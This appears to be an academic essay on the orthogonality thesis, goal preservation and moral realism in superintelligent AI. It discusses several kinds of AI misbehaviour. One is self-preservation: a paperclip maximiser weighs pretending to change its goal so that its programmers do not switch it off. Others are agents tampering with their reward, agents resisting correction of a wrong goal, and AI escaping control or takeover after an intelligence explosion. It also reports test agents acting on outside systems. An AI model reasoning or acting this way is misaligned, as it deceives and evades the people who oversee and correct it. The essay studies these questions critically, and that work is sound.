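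An AI researcher does need to know how to give a machine one final goal instead of another, though, because training shapes what a model pursues as well as what it can do. A good enough automated researcher could presumably work out how to rewrite its own final goals, so in this technical sense the ability to revise them probably does rise with G. But knowing how to change its goals wouldn't by itself give it a reason to do so. The skill would threaten the orthogonality thesis only if a motive for changing goals grew along with it. Chalmers's argument doesn't imply that this would happen, though it might in systems that learn their abilities and values together.

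An AI's skill at setting its successor's goals may even affect whether there is an explosion. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser can make 100 million paperclips by itself, or hand over its factories to a successor that could make a billion. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that the successor will want paperclips, the expected output is 50 million, so the maximiser builds no successor. If it learns to set goals well enough to raise the chance to 50 per cent, the expected output becomes 500 million and it builds the successor. In the first case it can build a better machine but has no motive to, which is one of Chalmers's defeaters. An AI researcher that did what its developers told it would not face this choice.

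### Explosion without escape

An intelligence explosion could produce a superintelligence, but the singularity claim also requires that the superintelligence escape human control, which may take different abilities.

An AI that was very good at finding better algorithms but poor at understanding people might drive AI research through many generations while people decided what to build and when to stop. Cunningham and colleagues allow for something like this by separating the narrow capabilities that feed back into AI research from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, which they think is more likely in the near term. They expect this mostly in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic also describes a future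 in which efficiency keeps rising, people keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more.

To escape, a machine would probably have to plan over long periods, obtain money and computing power, and predict how people would respond. Some research skills would help, since anyone who can run a large training job knows a lot about computer systems. But knowing how to speed up training wouldn't help much in predicting what an engineer will overlook. In Chalmers's terms, planning and social understanding would have to be among the capacities that rise with G, or the machine would have to acquire them another way. A machine that already had these abilities might also escape without improving itself.

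Speed is the main reason an intelligence explosion could let AI escape human control. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a sudden rise in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic likewise warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. There is also more work to supervise. Anthropic publicly reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its busiest internal platform in August. An automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These figures show that people see very little of the work directly, but they are also self-reported and don't show how many problems the system missed.

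In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing acted on outside systems in pursuit of their task. They evidently treated things beyond the test as relevant to it, which AlphaZero could never do. They didn't need to question the task to do this, and OpenAI's September report doesn't mention any that did. The case therefore counts against the idea that an agent able to look beyond its problem will automatically examine its goal. It doesn't show that these agents couldn't examine their goal, or that more capable ones wouldn't. A student who breaks into an office to steal an exam paper may never have asked whether the exam matters, but could if somebody raised the question.

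The incident was also a limited loss of control, because OpenAI could still intervene. On 20 July it shut down the service its training depended on, and later restored it with heavy restrictions. In August it restricted its Astra model further, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, OpenAI's computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. OpenAI could hold back one model, but the total computing power in use hardly changed, because about 85 per cent of what this freed went straight into research with other models.

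## A paperclip maximiser that can reconsider its goal

None of the agents discussed so far has changed its final goal by thinking about it. AlphaZero can't think about goals, AIXI-tl could write an essay about them without acting on it, and the agents that OpenAI tested in July apparently never questioned their task. Müller and Cannon expect a general intelligence to be different. A fair test of their view is a paperclip maximiser that understands ethics as well as engineering, can ask whether paperclips are worth making, and can rewrite its own goal.

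### Four ways to keep a goal

Müller and Cannon give four ways such a machine might still go on making paperclips. Häggström rules out two of them by definition: the machine can't reflect on its goal, or it revises the goal but doesn't act on the new one.

Häggström is less sure whether the machine would reflect on its final goal. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, because choosing those well is part of being intelligent. People seem to benefit from occasionally stepping back to look at their lives as a whole, and they do this more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it more still. Häggström admits that this is "extrapolating wildly", and he suspects that the answer depends on how designers build the machine.

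He defends the remaining possibility, that the machine would reflect on its final goal but rarely or never revise it, except in special situations.

### Why the machine would turn down a better goal

Suppose somebody persuades the maximiser to consider whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. With invented figures, it might expect 10^20 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10^12 if it switches. Keeping the goal yields 100 million times as many, so the machine keeps it.

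The machine could fully understand the case for ecosystems. It might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and still, in Dung's terms, have the ability to revise its goal but no motive to do so.

Bostrom thinks that keeping the final goal is in a sense even more fundamental than survival, especially for software. If a program can copy itself, deleting one copy does little harm to its goal as long as the other copies pursue the same goal. But if the program survives with a different goal, there may be nothing left to pursue the old one.

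Using decision theory, Gallow found in *Instrumental Convergence?* that even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards preserving them. But in some situations, the same reasoning favours changing them.

### Ultimatums, promises and green paperclips

In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser rewrites its goal because obeying leads to far more paperclips.

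The maximiser should obey only if it is more than about 99.9 per cent sure that the threat is real. If it could still make 10^20 paperclips when the captor is bluffing, then even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bluff, refusing would yield 10^17 paperclips on average. Häggström adds that the example works under the two classical versions of decision theory, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial version partly meant to help agents resist blackmail.

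Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) studied such exceptions more generally in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They argue that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off by the standard of its current one. For a paperclip maximiser, changing its goal may produce more paperclips than changing only its behaviour if other agents can see at least part of its utility function and treat it accordingly. If they can't, the machine could behave as the new goal would make it behave and keep its old one.

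In their opening story, the programmers of a maximiser with roughly human intelligence are frightened of it and may turn it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but they would realise that it had no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared them. It considers pretending to change its goal, but decides that they would be too likely to catch it. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Suppose that, if left on, it would make 10^20 paperclips with the old goal and half as many with the new one, and that its chance of being left on is 10 per cent with the old goal and 90 per cent with the new one. The old goal then yields 0.1 × 10^20 = 10^19 paperclips on average, and the new one yields 0.9 × 0.5 × 10^20 = 4.5 × 10^19.

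A maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents could give itself a strong dislike of green paperclips and let everyone know. The hostile agents would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of maximising the number of paperclips.

Bostrom lists similar exceptions, including two that don't depend on other agents. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may also discard a part of its utility function that takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to matter.

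Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The weak version is only that more or less any such combination is possible in some environment. These exceptions refute the strong version, because a clever agent surrounded by powerful rivals may have to give up its goal. They don't refute the weak version, which is enough to make a superintelligent paperclip maximiser possible.

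Miller and colleagues also expect an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around to keep its utility function, since it would have little reason to care how others treated it. A superintelligence that had escaped human control and had no rivals would be in that position. The exceptions would therefore be unlikely to protect people from such a machine, even though that is when people would most need protection. They might matter earlier, while the machine still depended on people who could inspect its goals.

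### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The argument for goal preservation assumes that a machine judges a change of goal by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved how much depends on this. They assumed that an agent can make any change to itself at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do, and compared three kinds of agent:

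- A hedonistic agent values each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if changing itself would have no effect on what it does later.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that always returns 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent values each step 10 per cent less than the one before, so a steady utility of 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose also that good chess earns an average of 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. After typing the command, the agent would no longer care how it played,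 and its play would earn only 0.05 a step under the original utility function, or 0.5 in total.

| Kind of agent | Value it expects if it keeps its goal | Value it expects if it types the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Leaves its goal alone |

The hedonistic agent gives up chess, and in the worst case cares from then on only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. The ignorant agent may wreck its own goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal realistic agent keeps acting well as judged by its original utility function, so any changes it makes to itself are essentially harmless. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal agent does not modify itself.

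The theorem has limits. A realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, since this changes the agent's evidence and not its goal. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct the mistake. And if they designed its utility function to change as it learned what they wanted, it would prefer to stop learning.

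The result counts against Müller and Cannon in one way, because it describes an agent that can change its goal, foresees exactly what would happen if it did, and chooses not to. But "realistic" agents are defined as judging the future by their present goal, and the theorem doesn't show that a very intelligent machine would have to be that kind of agent.

### Whether a final goal can be stable

Häggström defended the same assumption against the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a supremely intelligent maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so could never have had paperclip maximisation as its final goal. Its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal and then pursuing that one. Miller and colleagues reason in the same way about a machine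 that raises its internal measure of success without making any progress. They say a high measure was its final goal all along.

If every change of mind reveals a deeper goal that was there from the start, nothing could count as giving up a final goal through reflection. This protects goal preservation from counterexamples but makes the claim much less useful. Suppose Müller and Cannon are right that every general intelligence would drop a silly goal. Häggström could redescribe each of these machines as having a hidden clause about worthier goals. But then no general intelligence would have paperclips as its real final goal, and the orthogonality thesis would be false of general intelligence. The disagreement is about whether a superintelligence could lack the clause, which we can't settle by definition.

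Häggström admits that this is circular. He worries that objective moral truths might make such stable goals impossible, but other philosophers have different reasons for doubting that these goals would be stable.

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, but philosophers usually mean something stronger, the capacity to choose one's own goals. Totschnig thinks the usual case against machines having this capacity depends on questionable assumptions about what goals are. One difficulty is that a goal is about something, and an agent's idea of that thing can change. A priest whose goal was to please the gods would have to rethink it if he concluded that there were none. A paperclip maximiser would face a milder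 problem if it wondered whether a paperclip too small to hold paper still counts as a paperclip.

This is a good reason to doubt that a goal could stay exactly the same while all the machine's other beliefs changed, but a much weaker reason to expect the goal to get better. For example, the maximiser might decide that tiny paperclips do count, and fill the galaxy with them.

In *Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment* (2024), Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that human-like intelligence requires a human-like capacity to make choices that change one's deepest values, as a religious conversion might. If they are right, a machine that could never change its deepest values would not be generally intelligent in this human-like sense, which supports Müller and Cannon. But Tubert and Tiehen see the capacity as a danger, because a machine that helps choose its own values might abandon the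 ones people gave it. The capacity also doesn't rule out any particular goal, so a machine that had it could still choose to maximise paperclips.

### The timing problem

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler make a different objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They distinguish taking suitable means to one's ends from choosing one's ends for good reasons, and point out that arguments for goal preservation appeal only to the first kind of rationality. An agent is irrational in this sense when it has a goal and doesn't take a means that the goal requires. While the maximiser still wants paperclips, it hasn't abandoned its goal, and once it has abandoned the goal, it no longer has to take the means to it. So giving up the goal never makes the maximiser irrational in this sense.

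A similar idea appears in the general theory of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes three ways to resolve the conflict that arises when someone has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means. Someone who wants to run a marathon but doesn't intend to train could resolve the conflict by deciding to train, giving up the marathon, or no longer believing that she has to train for it, though the last seems less rational than the other two.

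The objection works against the claim that means-end rationality forbids losing a goal. It is weaker when applied to a machine that chooses by expected utility. Such a machine still wants paperclips when it decides whether to rewrite its goal, so rewriting it would mean choosing 10^12 paperclips over 10^20. The objection is stronger if the goal can change without a decision, or if the machine cares only about the present. A machine that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible in the next second would lose nothing by having a different goal afterwards.

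Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. It would show that a rational agent may abandon paperclips, but the thesis requires only that some possible agent would keep pursuing them. The timing problem casts more doubt on predictions about how a superintelligence would behave, because they often assume that any rational agent would protect its goal.

### Whether people revise their final goals

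Müller and Cannon draw their evidence about reflection mainly from people, who often reconsider their goals when two conflict and they have to decide which is more important. A machine with one final goal would have no such conflicts, except between different means to it, so it would lack one of the most common reasons for reflection. Müller and Cannon also mention that people can contemplate much deeper changes, such as becoming a vampire, an example from the philosopher L. A. Paul, even though it is hard to know beforehand what such a life would be like.

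It is less clear that people ever revise a *final* goal. A banker who retrains as a nurse changes only his means if he wanted money in order to be happy and found that nursing made him happier, but he changes a final goal if he wanted money for its own sake. Yet one can always say that he must have wanted happiness, or a worthwhile life, all along. Häggström made the same argument against Lindenfors.

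Dung offers two explanations for why people might revise their goals when a superintelligence would not. One is that people and AI systems are very different, and an AI's final goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning. The other is that people's final goals may be basic biological drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. But a hunger striker still wants food and acts on a political aim instead. If food is her final goal, as the second explanation implies, then another aim can override a final goal without changing it. A paperclip maximiser whose goal could be overridden in this way would be far less predictable than the one in the risk argument.

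Häggström thinks human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion rather than greater intelligence. People don't clearly understand their final goals, if they have any, so some try one goal after another and others are easily influenced. A superintelligence would know its own goals. The closest human comparison he offers is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for his next shot. Bostrom similarly suggests that people may let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

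The addict is an unfortunate example, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug. They judge their own desire not worth having, which is the kind of reflection Müller and Cannon have in mind. Häggström had himself listed the "messy case of human motivations" among four possible weaknesses in the theory he defends, in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), though he judged the criticisms far from conclusive. People show that a mind with many competing motives can reflect and change, but they are poor evidence for either side about a machine with a single motive.

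### A hundred redesigns

In an intelligence explosion, a machine's goal would have to survive many redesigns, and each could change it by mistake. If each of 100 redesigns independently keeps the goal with probability 0.99, the goal survives them all with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If each keeps it with probability 0.999, it survives them all with probability of about 0.90. The machine might also get better at preserving its goal as it became more intelligent. If the chance of a mistake starts at 0.01 and halves with every redesign, the goal survives any number of redesigns with probability of about 0.98.

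A maximiser might knowingly take this risk, just as it might build a successor whose goal was uncertain. Even if losing the goal meant making no paperclips, a 63 per cent chance of losing it would be worth accepting as long as the 100 redesigns multiplied output by more than 1/0.37, or about 2.7, when the goal survived. An intelligence explosion could presumably multiply output by far more.

A series of deliberate changes can also reverse an AI's goal. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser make their alliance binding by both adopting a goal that gives half its weight to each product. A third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 10 units of each product, while surrender would leave 40 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the shared goal, war scores 5 +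 5 = 10 and surrender scores 20, so the allies surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it chose each change according to the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by including a rule in its first change that any later change must also serve its original goal, but an ally would have less reason to trust a machine still bound by its old goal.

Changing a goal because of a copying error or a threat is different from changing it through moral insight. A person who gives up a goal because she sees that it is cruel is responding to something about the goal, and the same reason could lead people with different cruel goals to give them up. A copying error has nothing to do with whether the goal was worth having, so it can ruin a good goal as easily as a bad one, and a threat changes the goal to suit whoever makes the threat.

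Some made-up numbers show why drift doesn't remove the danger. Suppose one goal in ten is safe for people, and a random goal replaces the original whenever the redesigns destroy it. A machine that started as a paperclip maximiser would then have a 0.63 × 0.1, or about 6 per cent, chance of ending up with a safe goal, compared with zero if there were no drift. For a machine that started with a safe goal, the chance would be 0.37 + 0.06, or about 43 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there were no drift.

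Experiments on language models provide only limited evidence about this. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting, but every model they tested drifted to some degree. The drift correlated with a growing tendency to follow patterns in the preceding text as that text got longer. This is more like a copying error than a considered change of mind. The agents were also following assigned goals and didn't redesign themselves, and far more capable models have appeared since.

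## A superintelligence that knows moral truths

Moral insight, unlike a copying error or a threat, would change a machine's goal because of something about the goal itself. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence seems to imply a great deal of moral insight, since ethics is one of the "domains of interest" in which a superintelligence would greatly exceed people. It should therefore be better than any philosopher at working out what is right, though it is less obvious that it would then do what is right.

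### From knowing to wanting

Moral knowledge alone does not refute the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about goals, while knowledge is a kind of belief. Häggström's Go-playing machine, for example, could accept a moral criticism of its plan and carry the plan out anyway.

In the expected-utility formula, learning a fact changes the probabilities but not the utilities. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can build its factory over an inhabited valley, where it would make a billion paperclips, or in an empty desert, where it would make 800 million. If it learns that destroying the valley would be wrong, it still chooses the valley, because that yields more paperclips. Now suppose it also learns that outraged people have a 30 per cent chance of wrecking the valley factory before production starts. The valley's expected output falls to 0.7 × 1 billion = 700 million paperclips, so the machine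 chooses the desert. It is responding to a fact about what people believe, and would do the same if their moral beliefs were false.

Anyone who thinks that a superintelligence must be good therefore has to connect knowing with wanting. Häggström describes what this would take and calls the whole package the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It has three parts:

- Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
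- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these truths acts on them.

Häggström calls the claim about learning "moral cognitivism" and the claim about acting "moral internalism", but both are stronger than what philosophers usually mean by those names. Cognitivism is usually the view that moral statements express beliefs, which can be true or false. It doesn't imply that clever agents will find out which are true. Internalism usually means that sincerely judging an act to be right brings *some* motivation, or a reason, to do it. The package works only if an agent's moral motive outweighs its other motives. If a moral belief pulls a machine with a strength of 10 and its desire for paperclips pulls with a strength of 1,000, it makes paperclips.

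If all three parts are true, no superintelligence would pursue a goal that morality forbids, and the orthogonality thesis is false. Häggström is sceptical, and remarks how benign a universe would be if its laws guaranteed that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter strives for the good.

The package might still allow some very odd goals. If morality consists only of prohibitions, such as those against killing and stealing, a superintelligence could turn unclaimed asteroids into paperclips forever without breaking any of them. The orthogonality thesis would then hold for pointless goals but not for monstrous ones. If morality instead requires every agent to produce the best outcome it can, the package would allow very few goals.

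### Hume, Kant and what Bostrom needs

Followers of David Hume and followers of Immanuel Kant disagree about how knowledge relates to desire. According to *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Humeans think that a belief should change if it doesn't fit the world. They see no fault in a desire that doesn't fit the world, and the agent can try to change the world instead. In Hume's words, "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions."

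A reader named Joe objected in the comments that Hume did allow knowledge to change desires. If you want a glass of gin and learn that your glass holds petrol, you no longer want to drink it, but you still want gin. The discovery removes an instrumental goal without changing the final goal, as the orthogonality thesis predicts.

According to the post, Kantians think some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings would ultimately converge. Joe disputed this too. He wrote that Kantians see morality as a formal principle that anyone who acts at all has already accepted, and that it doesn't direct people towards any particular end. Kant also thought that people show the most moral worth when they do right despite wanting to do wrong. On this reading, a Kantian superintelligence might still want paperclips but refuse to make them out of people.

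But people often break the principle, so Kant's followers also need to explain why a more intelligent agent would break it less. Müller and Cannon read Kant as claiming that greater rationality or intelligence brings better moral insight and stronger moral motivation. Even if that claim is true, a dangerous machine might fall outside Kant's theory. The blog post points out that Kantian convergence would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals and plans, and that a short-sighted machine could be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without being such an agent.

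If Hume is right, the Tall Order fails, because no belief can motivate an agent by itself. Bostrom claims that his thesis doesn't presuppose Hume's view. Besides his three replies to the motivating belief objection, he considers the possibility that some moral facts necessarily motivate anyone who *fully comprehends* them. He argues that a machine could plan flawlessly and still lack some faculty that full comprehension requires. By analogy, a deaf engineer could know everything about a concert hall's acoustics without ever being moved by the music.

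This reply suits the orthogonality thesis, where "intelligence" means roughly skill at planning. It fits less well with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a machine that can't fully understand ethics falls short in one domain of interest. Bostrom could reply that his definition requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, or that a machine that planned better than everyone else would be dangerous whatever we called it.

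A critic can still object that a machine without the moral faculty might lack other abilities too. Most plans that affect people depend on predicting what they will do, which depends partly on their morals. Suppose a machine can't predict people well without grasping moral truths, and that grasping those truths compels it to obey them. Then no machine could be very good at pursuing a goal that harms people and that they would resist, unless they noticed the effects too late or the machine was so powerful that their resistance didn't matter. This would rule out a large share of possible goals.

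The step from predicting moral behaviour to grasping moral truth is doubtful. A historian can predict when Aztec priests would have made a sacrifice without believing that the gods needed one. To predict what people will do, a machine likewise needs to know what they believe about right and wrong, but not whether they are correct. The exceptions also matter a great deal, because a superintelligence that had already escaped control might be powerful enough to ignore human resistance.

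### The case for the package

Defenders of the package can draw an analogy with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch the fact that there are infinitely many primes, yet everyone expects a superintelligence to know it. If there are moral truths, it would be strange for a machine to understand calculus, logic and all of physics but not know that agony is bad. A machine that meant to deceive people would probably have to master moral philosophy too, and defenders find it hard to believe that it would never apply any of that philosophy to its own goal.

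They can also argue from human history that general reasoning may lead an agent beyond the purpose it was produced for. Evolution shaped people to have descendants, but people can reason their way to conclusions that don't help them do that, such as that the suffering of distant strangers matters.

They use Parfit's example of a man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. If he thought clearly, they argue, he would see that pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday as on any other day, and he would start to care about that pain too. Further thought might show him that it also makes no difference whose pain it is. An agent that came to value other people's pleasure and pain in this way would have changed its final goals because of what it understood.

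Others have tried to derive morality from the idea of action. Armstrong mentions András Kornai, who bases an argument about AI on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth reasoned, roughly, that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, and so must claim a right to them. He argued that the only basis for this claim is being an agent with purposes, so consistency requires the agent to grant the same right to every other agent with purposes. If the argument works, a paperclip maximiser that kills people contradicts itself.

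The Oxford University Press post makes a more speculative argument. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with almost any goal. A superintelligence trying to understand the universe completely might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that leads it to freely give up its earlier goals. People don't understand the universe well enough to rule this out.

These arguments make a better case for moral knowledge than for moral motivation. The comparison with mathematics, for example, shows at most that a superintelligence would *know* the moral truths, since knowing about prime numbers doesn't make an agent want more of them. The comparison is also weak as an argument about knowledge, because a mathematician can often refute a false claim by deriving a contradiction from it, but "only paperclips matter" doesn't seem to contradict itself. If moral reasoning works mainly by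 making an agent's views more consistent, a machine that starts from a bad but consistent view may never abandon it.

The man who doesn't care about his pain on Tuesdays already cares about it on every other day, so he can extend that concern to Tuesdays. Evolution also gave people some sympathy for others before they reasoned their way to caring about strangers. A paperclip maximiser, however, may have no concern for pain at all.

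Gewirth's argument depends on moving from needing something to claiming a right to it. A maximiser needs its power supply and would fight for it, but it doesn't have to think that anyone is obliged to provide it. It can recognise that other agents need their freedom too, without caring whether they get it. Similarly, a chess player who wants to win can consistently hope that her opponent, who also wants to win, will lose.

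Armstrong's examples also suggest that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good morals, at least among humans. He contrasts the humanitarian Charles Darwin with the vindictive Isaac Newton, and lists a few gifted scientists who did or supported terrible things, including Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. A defender can answer that none of them was intelligent enough to settle ethics, as a superintelligence might be. That is possible, but then the human record offers little support for the package either.

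### Dung's reply from the amoralist

Dung denies that knowing moral truths would necessarily make a superintelligence moral. He doesn't dispute that there are such truths or that a superintelligence would know them. He even accepts, for the sake of argument, a strong form of internalism, in which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.

Dung's reply begins with the amoralist, a familiar figure in ethics who understands moral theory very well but feels no motivation to act on it. An amoralist may even write excellent ethics papers and give good advice. He suggests that psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists can't accept that an amoralist sincerely judges that killing is wrong, but they don't usually deny that people could talk and reason this way. Some internalists hold that when an amoralist calls an act "wrong", he means only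 that other people call it wrong. Others hold that he hasn't fully mastered the concept.

Internalism, on this account, is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, much as "bachelors are unmarried" is a claim about who counts as a bachelor. That rule doesn't stop a bachelor from marrying. It only means that he is no longer a bachelor once he does. Similarly, internalism doesn't prevent a machine from saying that killing is wrong and then turning everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

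Dung argues that a machine unable to make real moral judgments could still be a superintelligence, though a defender might object that it has failed at ethics. The machine could correctly answer every question about what one ought to do. It would lack only the motivation that turns those answers into judgments, and Dung argues that this motivation has nothing to do with intelligence.

Dung's reply succeeds against internalism as philosophers usually defend it. It is less effective against the view that understanding a moral truth changes what a mind wants, so that anything able to understand cruelty well enough will recoil from it. Häggström's package requires this view, which is a claim about causes rather than about the use of a word. Defenders of the package can still make that claim, but they can't support it by citing the popularity of ordinary internalism. They would need an argument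 about how minds work, for instance that a machine can't learn to reason well without learning to care.

Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the one Dung grants. They think moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or who meet some other condition. A severely depressed man may know he ought to visit a friend and feel no inclination to go. A superintelligence might not meet the condition either, and even if it did, other desires might outweigh its moral motivation.

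### What the survey of philosophers can support

To show that the package has respectable premises, Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. These are the figures for specialists in metaethics, the field that studies what morality is:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
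| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

The share of metaethicists who accept both views is probably below 27 per cent, which is what we get by multiplying the two figures (0.65 × 0.41). Multiplying them would be right only if opinions about realism and internalism were independent. Dung thinks they clearly are not, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. That makes sense, since it is easier to explain why moral judgments always motivate if they express what people want than if they describe independent facts. If the same people answered both questions, the percentages alone imply only that the share is between about 7 per cent (65 + 41 − 100, using unrounded figures) and 41 per cent.

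Even the exact overlap wouldn't measure support for the Tall Order. The survey didn't ask whether people can know moral truths, though Dung thinks few philosophers doubt it. The figures also don't show how many internalists think that moral motivation always outweighs other motivations. Danaher is inclined to accept a version of the motivating belief objection, but he admits in the review excerpted in *Superintelligence 9* that philosophers have decent objections to both realism and internalism.

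Häggström accounts for this uncertainty by treating the package as having some probability of being true. He says the risk argument fails if the package is true and seems to work if it is false. Suppose someone gives the package a 25 per cent chance of being true, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it is false and zero if it is true. The overall risk is then 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 per cent. Häggström admits that it isn't clear how to assign probabilities to a claim in metaethics, but his conclusion requires only that the package isn't certain to be true.

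### Müller and Cannon's two repairs

Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the risk argument. One is relativism about goals, the view that no goal is better than any other. If so, an agent could never discover by reflection that its goal was mistaken, so even a general intelligence could have any goal. They reply that someone who defends the argument this way would have to say that extinction is a risk only "in my ethics" and might be a good outcome in someone else's, with no way even to discuss which ethics is better.

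Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is highly sceptical of moral realism, but discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He also cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks that moral statements express attitudes. Blackburn says that realists often do little more than thump the table and insist that it is *true* that you mustn't stomp on babies. He is just as certain that stomping on babies is wrong, but thinks the words "it is true that" add nothing.

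The complaint is fair, since people who reject moral realism can still argue about ethics by checking facts, exposing inconsistencies and appealing to values they share. Talk of risk doesn't depend on realism either. A family on a flood plain can call the river a risk without deciding whether their drowning would be objectively bad.

Even if relativism were true, it would also be a poor way to repair the risk argument, because a machine's goals could still change without any of them being mistaken. Someone who thinks that no taste in music is better than any other may still find that their own taste has changed after years of listening. The risk argument doesn't need relativism anyway, since someone can believe in moral truths and think that a machine could know them without caring about them.

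The other repair is to assume that a superintelligence could have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon connect this with weakness of will, but a weak-willed person usually has some motivation to do the right thing and gives in to a stronger desire. The machine in the risk argument might have no moral motivation at all, like Dung's amoralist.

They raise three questions about this repair: whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, whether a superintelligence could exist without motivation, and whether such a machine would be an existential risk. Only the first applies to a paperclip maximiser, which is strongly motivated to make paperclips. The other two concern a machine with no motivation at all, which might do nothing.

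Müller and Cannon also say that anyone who accepts this repair no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They are right, but this helps the risk argument, which requires only that some fatal goal be possible. Dung's reply gives them good reason to accept that possibility, because even strong internalism allows for a machine that reasons perfectly about ethics and ignores its conclusions.

### Whether a moral superintelligence would be safe

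Even if the Tall Order is true, people would be safe only if morality favours their survival. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Häggström discusses, Bostrom considers whether the true morality might be hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires agents to produce as much pleasure and as little pain as they can. A moral superintelligence would then have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are surely not that arrangement, so the machine would kill everyone and turn their matter into hedonium.

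Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people let almost all of the accessible universe become hedonium and keep a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for themselves. The preserve would take up about one galaxy in a hundred billion. But a strict utilitarian machine would refuse even this, because a galaxy of hedonium contains far more pleasure than a galaxy of human civilisations. The compromise is available only if people can choose the machine's values, as Häggström recognises, and they couldn't if the whole Tall Order were true.

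Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction is ethically best. They think there are some arguments for this view, for example in an evolutionary framework, and note that extinction might not harm anyone. But they say this view would go against the spirit of calling extinction a "risk", and that those who warn about AI don't hold that extinction would be both right and sad. Häggström answers that Bostrom's passage comes very close to that position. Dung thinks that if extinction really were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it.

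The risk argument's conclusion is about whether humanity survives, so a morality that required human extinction would make that conclusion more likely to be true. To show that a moral superintelligence is safe, one would need a further claim about what morality requires. A morality that forbids killing innocent people would supply that claim, but hedonistic utilitarianism might not. Also, if a machine said that ethics required human extinction, people couldn't easily tell whether it was right, mistaken or lying.

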